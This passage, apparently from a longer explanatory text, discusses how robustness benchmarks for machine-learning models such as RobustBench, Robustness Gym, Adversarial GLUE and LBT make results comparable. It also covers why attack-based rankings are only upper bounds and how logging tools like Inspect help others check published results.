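where i runs over all the colour values in the image and ε is a small number. If ε is 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker can change every value in the picture, but none by more than 4. People would hardly ever see a different object after so small a change, so the original label is nearly always still right. A text has no comparable measure, since replacing one word can reverse its meaning.

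The evaluation code for ImageNet also uses a fixed 10% of the test images, so everyone starts from the same pictures, which avoids the problem of the rebuilt slice. The two rankings are also separate, so readers can't assume that a drop under attack and a drop from blur are on the same scale, a mistake that the layout of a Robustness Report allows.

RobustBench had more than 120 evaluations covering more than 80 models when its version 1.0 came out in November 2021, two months after the last Robustness Gym release. Its ranking probably helped, because it gives researchers a reason to submit their models and lets readers find them in one place. Its developers maintained it for several more years, with the latest code change in March 2025 and the latest PyPI release in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

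Such a ranking can change even when the procedure is fixed. Each model's score is the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack in a fixed set. Since no set of attacks tries every change the limit allows, this score is only an upper bound on the quantity people care about, the share of images the model classifies correctly under all allowed changes. The bound may be much looser for one model than for another, so stronger attacks could reorder the models.

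For example, model f might score 60% against S and model h 55%. If someone then adds an attack to S that exploits a weakness in f, the scores might become 35% and 50%, which reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, new attacks routinely get past sets that people had considered sufficient, and published rankings hold only for a limited time if a fixed set doesn't represent safety. The review presents this as an assumption that earlier work had not validated, so it doesn't establish how often a particular ranking would change.

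Results are also harder to compare when a model's answers involve chance. *Auto-ART* lists the habit of testing such models with a single random draw among the untested assumptions. The same concern applies to Robustness Gym's random transformations, since one draw is enough for a large slice but can mislead on a small one.

The table sets out what each design fixes for teams that never speak to one another.

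| Design | Test inputs | Labels | Procedure | What ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Gym | The same only if teams exchange the finished slices | From the original data, with an optional check | Each team's choice, apart from the Standard Report | The code that builds and opens slices |
| LBT | Each user's choice of dataset | From the dataset | The same training and tuning within an experiment | The code and its links to other tools |
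| Adversarial GLUE | The same texts for everyone | Confirmed by crowdworkers | The same scoring on fixed texts | The match between the texts and newer models |
| RobustBench | The same original images | From the original images, with a limit on changes | Standardized for each ranking | The strength of the attacks |

### Keeping a record of every answer

Another way to make results comparable is to publish more than the final score. Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, logs each run's settings, examples, model answers and scores. The versioned tests in Inspect Evals run on Inspect.

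With such a log, a reader of the published SNLI report could have checked whether the 39 pairs with negated premises had sensible labels, found out which 700 pairs were missing from the keyboard slice, and matched each attacked text with its original. The reader could also have corrected any wrong labels and recomputed the scores from the stored answers without running the model again. The log would have shown which texts each model was tested on, although texts generated by attacking one model would still not have been a fair test of another.

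Logs of this kind help other teams only if their owners publish them, and in 2020 just 6.0% of the models on Hugging Face had a card with any evaluation information. Narayan and colleagues tried to make publishing easier with LBT, which uploads an experiment and its settings to a shared database when the user adds one command-line option. Other users can then search for the experiment, download it and rerun it.
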